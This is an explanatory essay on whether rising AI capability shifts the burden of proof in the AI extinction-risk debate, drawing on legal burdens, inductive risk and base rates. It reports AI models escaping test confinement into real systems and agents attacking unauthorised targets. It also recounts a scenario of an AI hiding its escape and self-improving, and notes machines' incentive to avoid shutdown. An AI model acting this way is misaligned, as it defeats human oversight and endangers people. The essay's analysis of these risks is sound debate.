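# Whether AI capability gains shift the burden of proof in the debate over AI existential risk

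## What is being argued, and by whom

The debate over AI existential risk is about whether artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable among academics. For most of the time since Turing wrote, the machines in question did not exist, and both sides argued largely from thought experiments. They now have real systems to argue about, and those systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected.

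Some people argue, and others dispute, that AI has advanced so much faster than expected that the burden of proof has shifted from those who warn of existential risk to those who doubt it. The side with the burden of proof must support its claim, and loses by default if it can't. Where the burden falls therefore matters even to someone with no firm view about AI, because it determines which side prevails when neither can prove its case.

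### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) would keep the term mainly for extinction, since most of the AI discussion is about that, but they note that philosophers such as Toby Ord also count permanent collapse and dystopias with no way out. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the Canadian outlet The Hub about a scenario in which companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until people control nothing that matters. The wider meaning covers this scenario, but the narrow one would not, at least at first. Because the wider meaning includes more than extinction, an estimate of the probability of extinction is only a minimum for the probability of an existential catastrophe,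 which could be a good deal higher. Neither meaning sets a date, so a catastrophe eighty years off would still qualify.

Capability means what an AI system can do when given a task, and propensity means what it tends to do in given circumstances. The two can differ, since one model may be able to break into a bank's computers but never try, while a weaker one may try and fail. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. This is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, roughly as humans do.

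Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, gave The Hub two reasons to expect trouble with this. First, people find it very hard to write down exactly what they want, so the goal they give a machine may differ from the one they had in mind. Second, almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running and to control its surroundings, since it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Alignment alone would not make AI safe, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a murderer. Swoboda and colleagues therefore treat accidents and misuse as a separate route to extinction, with biological and chemical weapons as the main worry.

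Present harms are the ones AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, dangerous advice from chatbots and use in war.

### Four positions

Bengio is one of the concerned, who think an existential catastrophe is probable enough to call for action now. One can hold this view without expecting superhuman AI soon. Bengio told The Hub in June 2023 that he did not know when it would come, and that the missing ingredients might take a few years or decades to find. He said he would worry even if it were twenty years away, because societies prepare slowly. He did not think GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was dangerous by itself. But recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI, and he pointed out that they had come from more computing power and data, without new science.

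Capability sceptics doubt existential risk because they doubt that AI will become powerful enough. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, made this case in the same series of interviews in 2023, when discussing the systems of that time. She argued that humans learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn is never put into words. Because a language model trains passively on text, she did not think it could have that kind of knowledge. She also saw no evidence that AI would soon become autonomous enough to replace people in every part of their work. Of the four positions, hers is the most sensitive to new evidence about what AI can do.

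A danger sceptic expects very powerful AI but doubts that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known example is Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He told The Hub that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930, before the engine existed. He thinks the wish to dominate evolved in certain social species (baboons have it, orangutans do not), and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. If a design turned out to be unsafe, he argues, people would not build it. More recently, the technology journalist Carl Franzen argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did not, people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. Better models do not refute this, because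 if intelligence brings good values, a more intelligent model should be more reassuring. The dispute with Franzen has to be about whether intelligence does bring good values.

Finally, some critics put present harms first. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch has called for attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues report both views. This position is about priorities, so someone could hold it and still think extinction fairly likely, though few do.

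Several of the people just named hold more than one of these positions. Mitchell doubts the capability, and Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which she also doubted the danger. She said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that the focus on existential threats draws attention from things that matter now. Franzen mainly fears that people will use AI to hurt other people, which Tegmark would count as a route to extinction if the weapon were destructive enough. People worried about existential risk can also care about present harms. The press release for their best-known public statement called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel.

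LeCun's lack of concern about AI's dangers rested partly on a forecast about its capabilities. He told The Hub that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are "intrinsically unsafe". This did not trouble him because he thought they lacked components essential for human-level intelligence, and he bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. If language models did reach human-level intelligence, his 2023 argument would give grounds for concern, though his other argument, that machines have no drive to dominate, would be unaffected.

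### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which no doubt helped so many people agree on it. It showed that prominent researchers and executives took the risk seriously, but it offered no argument for skeptics to answer.

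Three weeks later, on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued in Toronto for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", against LeCun and Mitchell (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). In his interview before the debate, Tegmark made an early form of the claim that capability gains shift the burden of proof. He said that most AI researchers had thought only three years earlier that mastery of language was decades away, and he mocked people who admit they do not know how these systems work or when superhuman AI will arrive, yet are sure there is no need to worry. LeCun replied to the first point that the public is astonished because it sees products appear all at once, while researchers had watched the progress build up over years and found it much less surprising.

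The audience's overall support for the resolution hardly changed. The most detailed account, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), openly sides with those concerned about existential risk ("x-risk"). Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution, and 92 per cent said that they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, which showed 64 per cent support. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, which is not quite right, since a net shift of three points can hide larger movements in both directions. The shift may also be noise, because the number of replies is unknown.

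Two comments under von Wendt's account are more informative than the vote. In one, a reader unpersuaded by Tegmark accused him of reversing the burden of proof, so people were already arguing about who had to prove what in 2023. In the other, Bengio corrected von Wendt, who had given "10 to 50 per cent" as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all, and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop. Von Wendt, a careful and sympathetic listener, had mistaken an estimate of capability for an estimate of danger. This mistake is easy to make, especially when people argue that capability gains shift the burden of proof.

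Three years later, the warnings came from further inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped their confines and got into real computer systems without permission. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the two companies, publicly resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He placed the burden of proof on those who would hurry through alignment in a race, which he said "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to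 Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had no plans to leave, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply. Hubinger said that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate is a personal judgement, given without a calculation. His remark about lacking a plan is in some ways weightier, since it concerns work he directs.

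The heads of the companies followed on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published an essay calling for slower capability gains. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to "pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

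Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn about alignment was, in Amodei's comparison, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Amodei's view, current models can do these things, so extra time would now teach researchers something. Amodei's other reasons for slowing down now are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. The argument about what researchers could learn rests on capability gains, but it supports only the modest conclusion that a slowdown has become more useful. Someone could accept that without raising their estimate of the danger.

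David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the whole thing was a bid to capture regulation "or an election-season psyop". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted a coordinated slowdown, and quotes Altman as saying that pacing does not mean stopping. Other sceptics suspect that such warnings mainly serve to make the companies' products look all-powerful. Coxon had tried to rebut that charge in advance by writing that this was no "marketing stunt". In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, since the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

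How far public opinion moved is unclear. Franzen cites a poll dated 9 September 2026 in which 64 per cent of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. But the Center for AI Safety was already citing a poll in May 2023 in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The questions differ too much for the two polls to show a trend, but the results weakly suggest that most people were uneasy well before the events of September.

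In 2023, the heads of three leading companies had already signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and a Toronto audience had backed the side concerned about AI risk by two to one. Since then, models have become far more capable, some have broken into real systems, and people who build them have given numerical estimates of the risk. These developments bear on different claims. More capable models count against what Mitchell said in 2023 but barely affect what Franzen says now. Hubinger's figure is testimony, and its value depends on how well anyone can estimate such a risk. A slowdown might be sensible even if the risk is low. Whether the burden of proof now falls on the doubters therefore depends on what would have to change for it to shift, which neither side in Toronto asked.

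## What a burden of proof is and what can move it

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim or lose by default. It comes with a presumption, which is what people take as true, or do, until someone meets the burden. It also comes with a standard of proof, which is how strong the support has to be. In a criminal trial, the presumption is innocence, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Outside the courtroom, people who say the burden has shifted rarely explain which of these has changed, and sometimes they mean only that the evidence has got stronger.

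### In a courtroom

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody answers it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury to the required standard. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, illustrate the difference with a woman who shoots and kills a robber in her house. She has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once she has, the prosecution has to persuade the court that it was not self-defence. If conflicting evidence leaves it unclear whether the robber was threatening her with a gun or running away, the prosecution has failed and she goes free.

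In their other case, they imagine a law that makes a doctor liable for harm to a patient unless the doctor shows he was not negligent. If nobody can establish whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines, he loses. The court is equally unsure of the decisive fact in both cases, and only the burden of persuasion explains why the woman wins and the doctor does not.

*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum 1994) points out that the burden of proof matters only where there is doubt. If the jury is certain who caused an injury, it makes no difference who had to prove it. If the evidence is completely uninformative, the side with the burden loses. Anywhere in between, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. The usual standard in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so a plaintiff whose claim the jury finds exactly 50 per cent likely still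 loses.

Courts choose a standard of proof partly by asking who should suffer from mistakes. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court kept to the preponderance standard because it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". American courts require stronger proof, "clear and convincing evidence", before the government can revoke a person's citizenship or end their rights as a parent.

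On the usual account, given in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010), the burden of persuasion stays with one side for the whole trial, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. American federal courts follow this pattern in civil cases under Rule 301, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*. A presumption requires the other side to produce evidence against it but normally does not shift the burden of persuasion. Some legal writers add a tactical burden, which falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now. Much of the talk about burdens in the AI debate seems to be about this tactical burden. When a model breaks out of a test and into real computer systems, people who thought AI harmless have new evidence to answer, but it does not follow that they should lose whenever the matter remains in doubt.

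### Between two speakers

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, did more than anyone to bring presumptions into the general study of argument. For Whately, a claim with a presumption in its favour stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes his warning that a presumption does not mean "a preponderance of probability in its favour". A court would presume a defendant innocent even if most people who came to trial were guilty.

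Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of existing institutions and against anything contrary to prevailing opinion, but he saw that presumptions can conflict. A reformer who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders should have to prove it necessary. Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to presumptions in this way, since a law that slows AI developers down would be a change, but so would superintelligence. Whately relied on common sense to decide which presumption is stronger, and Godden and Walton reasonably complain that this does not help much.

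His view of experts is more useful here. He held that there is a fair presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field. He also held that there is a counter-presumption that experts are biased towards whatever makes them look superior to outsiders, and he thought this often weighed just as much. Some people have a similar suspicion that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products look all-powerful.

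The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick raised a more basic difficulty in 1884, which is that nobody in an ordinary argument has a court's authority to set presumptions and enforce them. If someone puts the burden in the wrong place, Sidgwick wrote, the only penalty is that the claim goes untested and an inquiring audience stays unconvinced. Demanding proof from an opponent therefore amounts to asking a favour. This is a problem for anyone who declares that the burden in the AI debate has shifted, since nobody has to accept the declaration.

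A burden can exist without a judge, though, if someone is waiting to decide. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B wants M not to. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. A has the burden entirely because M won't invest if unsure. (B still takes a risk by staying silent, because even a weak argument from A may convince M.) Similarly, if a government will not regulate AI until someone persuades it to, those who want regulation have the burden in practice, however good their evidence is and whether or not the burden should be theirs.

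The burden of proof also depends on what a speaker asserts. Walton and Macagno distinguish debates in which both speakers have a claim to prove from those in which one has a claim and the other only needs to cast doubt on it. A danger sceptic who says that nobody has shown why a powerful AI would turn on people is only casting doubt. Franzen, who holds that sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity's existence, has made a claim of his own, so he owes some support for it, as he did before the recent gains in capability.

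### When someone has to act

The required strength of evidence also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because nobody ever completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on the seriousness of an error. People should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

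Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the idea to laboratory studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Some animals get cancer without any exposure, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. For a given test, a stricter standard leads to fewer false positives (seeing a danger that is not there) but more false negatives (missing a real one). A better test, for example one with more animals, could reduce both.

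Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court argued in *In re Winship* (1970) that the standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If juries could convict on a preponderance of the evidence, he reasoned, they would free fewer guilty people but convict far more innocent ones. Because convicting an innocent person is so much worse than freeing a guilty one, courts accept that some guilty people will go free. In an emergency room, sending home someone who is having a heart attack could kill them, while an unnecessary blood test does little harm, so a doctor will test a patient with chest pain on a suspicion far too weak for a criminal conviction. The same doctor would not operate on that suspicion, because needless surgery can also kill.

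The emergency room example also shows that the evidence needed depends on the action, even when the diagnosis is the same. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this point against Rudner. Tests on a sample might make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That could be enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so there is no single answer to whether one should accept that the vaccine is safe. It would be just as odd to expect one standard of proof for the claim that AI could destroy humanity. Evidence that justifies funding more safety research might be much too weak to justify a ban.

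If one is willing to put numbers on the costs, one can calculate how probable the harm has to be. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction r of a possible loss L, and that the loss has probability p if nobody takes the precaution. On average the precaution saves p × r × L. It is worth taking when this is more than it costs, that is, when prL > C, or

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which is 1/500, or 0.2 per cent, when C = 1, L = 1,000 and r = 0.5. If the probability of the loss is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10, and halving it saves 5 at a cost of 1. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the precaution saves only 0.5 and is not worth its cost. So someone who is 99 per cent sure that the loss will not happen should still take the precaution. The philosopher Huw Price calls this effect of high stakes "big bang, low bar".

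Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates admits he is not confident of everything he has said, but insists that people are better off inquiring than assuming there is nothing to find. Jeffrey assigned knowledge a value of 1,000, "for amusement", and calculated that inquiry would be rational even if the chance of success were only 0.001.

The formula is crude. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, which not everyone accepts. It also leaves out any new risks the precaution creates, unless C includes them. And r is easy to forget when L is enormous, but a catastrophic risk does not by itself justify a precaution that hardly reduces it. If the precaution in the example removed only 0.5 per cent of the loss instead of half, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

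### Three things that "shift" can mean

Someone who says the burden has shifted may mean that new evidence has raised p. They may mean that the threshold has moved because C, r or L has changed. Or they may mean that the default has changed, so that the other side now loses if nobody offers any evidence or argument.

If doctors start reporting heart attacks among people who take a painkiller already on sale, the probability that it is dangerous goes up. If a rival company instead brings out an equally good painkiller, nobody has learned anything new about the old one, but withdrawing it would now harm patients less, so a suspicion that regulators rightly ignored last year might be enough to act on. A legislature could also decide that companies may not sell a drug until they have shown it to be safe. A company with no trial results could then no longer sell a drug that the old law allowed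 it to sell.

A bridge can illustrate the same comparison with numbers. Suppose a collapse would cost 1,000, and closing the bridge for repairs would cost 1 and halve the risk. The threshold for closing it is then a 0.2 per cent chance of collapse. Engineers estimate the chance at 0.1 per cent, so the bridge stays open. If an inspector finds a crack and the engineers raise their estimate to 0.5 per cent, the city should close it. If there is no crack but a second bridge opens nearby, closing the first might cost only 0.1. The threshold would then fall to 0.02 per cent, and the original estimate of 0.1 per cent would be high enough to justify closing the bridge. Or the city could adopt a rule that any bridge without a recent safety certificate must close. An uncertified bridge would then close even though it was no weaker than before.

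One of these changes can happen without the others. A small crack that raised the estimate from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent would be evidence of danger, but the bridge should still stay open.

Two of Solum's legal examples show how easily new evidence can be confused with a new default. In one, a servant sees Tom read and burn his mother's will, which left all her money to either him or his brother. Without a will the sons share the money equally, so Tom gained by burning the will only if it favoured his brother. His act is evidence of what the will said, and Tom now has to prove that it did not favour his brother. In the other, a company shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a competitor sues it. Because the shredding was routine, it is not evidence of what was in the files. A court could still presume that evidence a company unreasonably destroys would have counted against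 it, and so make the company prove that it broke no law. The burden of persuasion moves in both examples, contrary to the usual account, but only the burning of the will makes one side's claim more probable.

The claims made in the AI debate also differ in this way. When Tegmark said in 2023 that AI had mastered language decades earlier than most researchers expected, he was offering evidence that AI will become very powerful, which is only one part of p. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely such progress is if the danger is real than if it is not. Amodei's argument that safety researchers can now learn more from extra time is a claim that r has risen, at least for a slowdown. Coxon wanted extraordinary confidence from those who would rush through alignment in a race, which is a proposal about the default and the standard of proof. Evidence about AI systems could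 directly support Tegmark's or Amodei's claim, but Coxon also needs an argument about which side should lose when the question is unsettled.

Capability gains can also raise the threshold. If better AI would bring new medicines or cheaper energy, delaying it means giving up more than it did when systems were weak, so C rises. Someone could therefore agree that AI has become more dangerous and still think the case for a slowdown has weakened. Whether they would be right depends on how much each quantity has changed.

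### Whether probabilities would be enough

This suggests an objection to talking about burdens of proof at all, since it seems a careful reasoner could estimate p, C, r and L and compare the costs without mentioning them. Jeffrey took roughly this view of science, suggesting that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that theorists had been too hasty in transferring burdens of proof from law to everyday argument. A court has to make a practical decision, but people in a discussion often only want to become more or less confident of something, which doesn't require a threshold.

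The objection seems right as a point about belief. The legal scholar Richard Gaskins described a common style of public argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". This is a bad argument whichever side uses it, because a lack of proof that AI is dangerous does not make it safe, or vice versa. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should keep that estimate whichever side has the burden of proof.

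Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should stick to probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. This reply doesn't quite work, because a person can be 70 per cent confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about their confidence. Douglas has a better reply. Scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods and decide which data to trust, long before they have a result to report, and the public never sees most of these choices. A reported probability may therefore reflect someone's view of which errors matter. That is a good reason to ask how people arrived at their estimates, but it does not show that anyone needs a burden of proof.

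The better case for burdens is that institutions have to act while people still disagree. A criminal court cannot return a verdict of 40 per cent guilty. While a regulator considers a drug, the company either may or may not sell it, so there is a default even if nobody deliberately chose one. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, while LeCun regards safety as an ordinary engineering problem. Because their values of p differ, they could agree on every other value in the formula and still reach opposite conclusions. The legal scholar Ronald Allen, replying to Gaskins, defended burdens in court on similar grounds. Courts have to decide with incomplete knowledge, and both sides know the standard before the trial begins.

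Sometimes there may be no usable probability. Solum calls this ignorance, as opposed to risk, where one can estimate the chances. His example is ice cream that may be too cold to enjoy. With no information, one might give "too cold" and "just right" a probability of one half each. Adding "almost too cold" to the list lowers the probability of "too cold" to one third, although the ice cream hasn't changed. Preparing for the worst means giving up good things because of a risk of unknown size, while hoping for the best means accepting that risk to keep them. Solum concludes that no strategy is clearly the rational one in general. Macagno and Walton describe legal presumptions as practical devices that let reasoning go forward when there is too little evidence.

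A default does not remove the ignorance, and an institution can choose a bad default. A sensible choice depends on which mistake would be worse and how likely each is, so the objector's probabilities still matter, however rough they are. Greater capability could be a good reason to change a default if it makes one kind of mistake much more harmful. But a parliament, court or regulator would still have to make the change. Until one does, those who want AI developers to slow down have to persuade somebody, even if they are right about the risk.

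## Extraordinary claims against extreme stakes

The burden of proof can have shifted onto people who doubt AI existential risk only if it once lay elsewhere. Many sceptics think it has always been on those who warn of the risk, because the end of humanity is an extraordinary prediction. Other people think it was on the doubters all along, because the stakes are so high. Both sides are applying general rules that predate language models, and neither rule is about how capable AI has become.

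### Marc Andreessen's argument

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). He complained that people who warn of extinction never say what would falsify their hypothesis and fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!"

He made a similar case on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, use language models to break arguments from that podcast into their premises, including premises the speaker left unstated. (Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.) In a 2026 revision of the paper, Andreessen's argument runs roughly like this:

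1. Arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation rather than science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
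6. So the arguments are unfounded speculation.

Andreessen left the fourth premise unstated. It is the premise that puts the burden of proof on the other side, so it needs the most support.

On testability, Truong and colleagues compare Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for much longer than most. Yudkowsky described an AI that finds security flaws, escapes to computers nobody is watching closely, hides its escape and improves itself until it can kill everyone. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws or tries to hide what it is doing. They can't test the last step, because if it happened, nobody would be left to report the result. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) argues that researchers can analyze a risk without a historical frequency by studying mechanisms and testing components.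 But he says a credible forecast should explain which observations would change it. Andreessen is right to demand this, and some people who warn about AI have not supplied it. Even a completely untestable claim could be true, though, so premise 2 gives no reason to think humanity is safe.

The alleged contradiction in premise 5 is weaker. A first-rate surgeon who reads the wrong chart will use the same skill to remove the wrong kidney. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at pursuing a goal that its developers had specified badly. It might well notice that they had meant something else, but it would also have to care about what they meant to act on it. Franzen may be right that a sufficiently intelligent system would care about humanity, but denying this is not contradictory.

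### What makes a claim extraordinary

The rule in premise 3 is arithmetically sound. The odds on a claim after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who initially puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 0.1 per cent, about 1,100 to reach 10 per cent, and about 10,000 to reach an even chance.

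The stronger a claim is, the more evidence it needs. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the blogger daveshap applies this rule to the claim that "AI will probably kill everyone". The rule is a strong objection to that wording. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent needs less evidence, and the claim only that the risk is too high to ignore needs even less.

Choosing the starting probability is harder, since the 1 in 10,000 was only an illustration. An event isn't improbable just because it would be terrible or unprecedented, though people often call claims extraordinary for those reasons. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be both, but its probability depends on how many large asteroids cross the Earth's path.

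In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) identifies the extraordinary claim more carefully than Andreessen does. He is sceptical that within a few years AI will automate most AI research, quickly produce superintelligence and transform the world very soon afterwards. His first reason, which he calls "default scepticism", is that "crazy things rarely happen", and this transformation would be the largest and fastest in human history.

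If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only changes of that size in the past 12,000 years, there have been two in 1,200 decades, so the chance of one in any given decade is roughly 1 in 600. Comparing superintelligence with electricity or the internet gives a different answer. Important new technologies appear fairly often, so the arrival of powerful AI would not be very surprising. A rapid transformation would be, because, as Williams points out, electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

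The view is extraordinary largely because of its timetable. Default scepticism therefore counts heavily against a prediction for the next few years, but much less against the claim that superintelligence will arrive at some point this century. This scepticism is mainly about how quickly AI will become powerful, so better AI systems could reduce it, but they would not answer Andreessen's complaint that the story of extinction is untestable.

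Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, goes further than Williams. She calls the claim that AI is likely to be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to perform to build a machine smarter than us, because anyone who knew would already have built one. Her colleague Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could ever have had grounds to expect an invention before somebody made it. He quotes Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could predict the wheel would already know how to build it. Häggström's objection seems right. And if nobody knows what building such a machine would take, we can't rule out that it will take only a few years.

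### The base rate of human extinction

Another way to choose a starting figure is to use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, as forecasters usually do. Humans have never gone extinct, so some critics argue that the base rate is zero and that any estimate of the risk from AI should start there. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) similarly objects to Hubinger's figure on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one.

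A starting probability of exactly zero can't be right, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who started there could watch AI kill half of humanity and still see no chance of it killing the rest. Andreessen objected that nothing could falsify the views of people who warn of existential risk, and the same objection applies to this position.

The fact that something has never happened also doesn't mean its probability is zero. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing anyone before *Challenger* exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of a failure after n successes as 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 26 here. For the roughly 3,000 centuries that humans have existed, the same rule gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction per century. This shows how far above zero a risk can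 be despite a perfect record, but it is not a serious estimate of the danger from AI.

The human record has a stranger defect, which is that nobody could ever discover that their own species had died out. People can find the bones of other extinct species, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. If half of a thousand inhabited planets were dangerous and half were safe, the dangerous ones would have fewer survivors after a few thousand years, but no survivor on either kind would find a past extinction of their own species. The absence of one therefore would not help them work out which kind of planet they were on. The length of time they had survived might tell them something, though philosophers disagree about how much.

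Humanity's long survival is evidence mainly about dangers that were there all along, such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. In *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, the blogger ralphburton1 accuses Andreessen of reasoning like a turkey, which is safe every day until the farmer kills it. Humans have been the most intelligent species for 300,000 years, so their survival is weak evidence about what would happen if they stopped being so.

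Yann LeCun compares AI with turbojets, and in the podcast interview that Truong and colleagues analyse, he adds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts that people recover from mistakes in fields such as cybersecurity, but says that an existential risk gives no second chance. They disagree about the reference class, meaning the set of past cases that one treats as similar. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers studied crashes. AI belongs in the same class if its failures are mostly small at first, but not if one of the early failures could kill everyone, in which case the history of jet engines offers little reassurance.

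Past predictions of the end of the world give sceptics a better reference class than either humanity's survival or jet engines. Those predictions have all been wrong. Anyone alive to check would find the same, since a correct prediction would have left no survivors, but the number of false alarms still shows how readily people predict doom when none is coming. That is a good reason to start with a low but nonzero probability, and to expect those who give the latest warning to explain why this case is different. It does not justify dismissing the warning before hearing their explanation.

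### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price (2023) argues instead, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" because he thought well-qualified people, including the editors of *Nature*, were dismissing existential risk from AI without considering how sure they needed to be.

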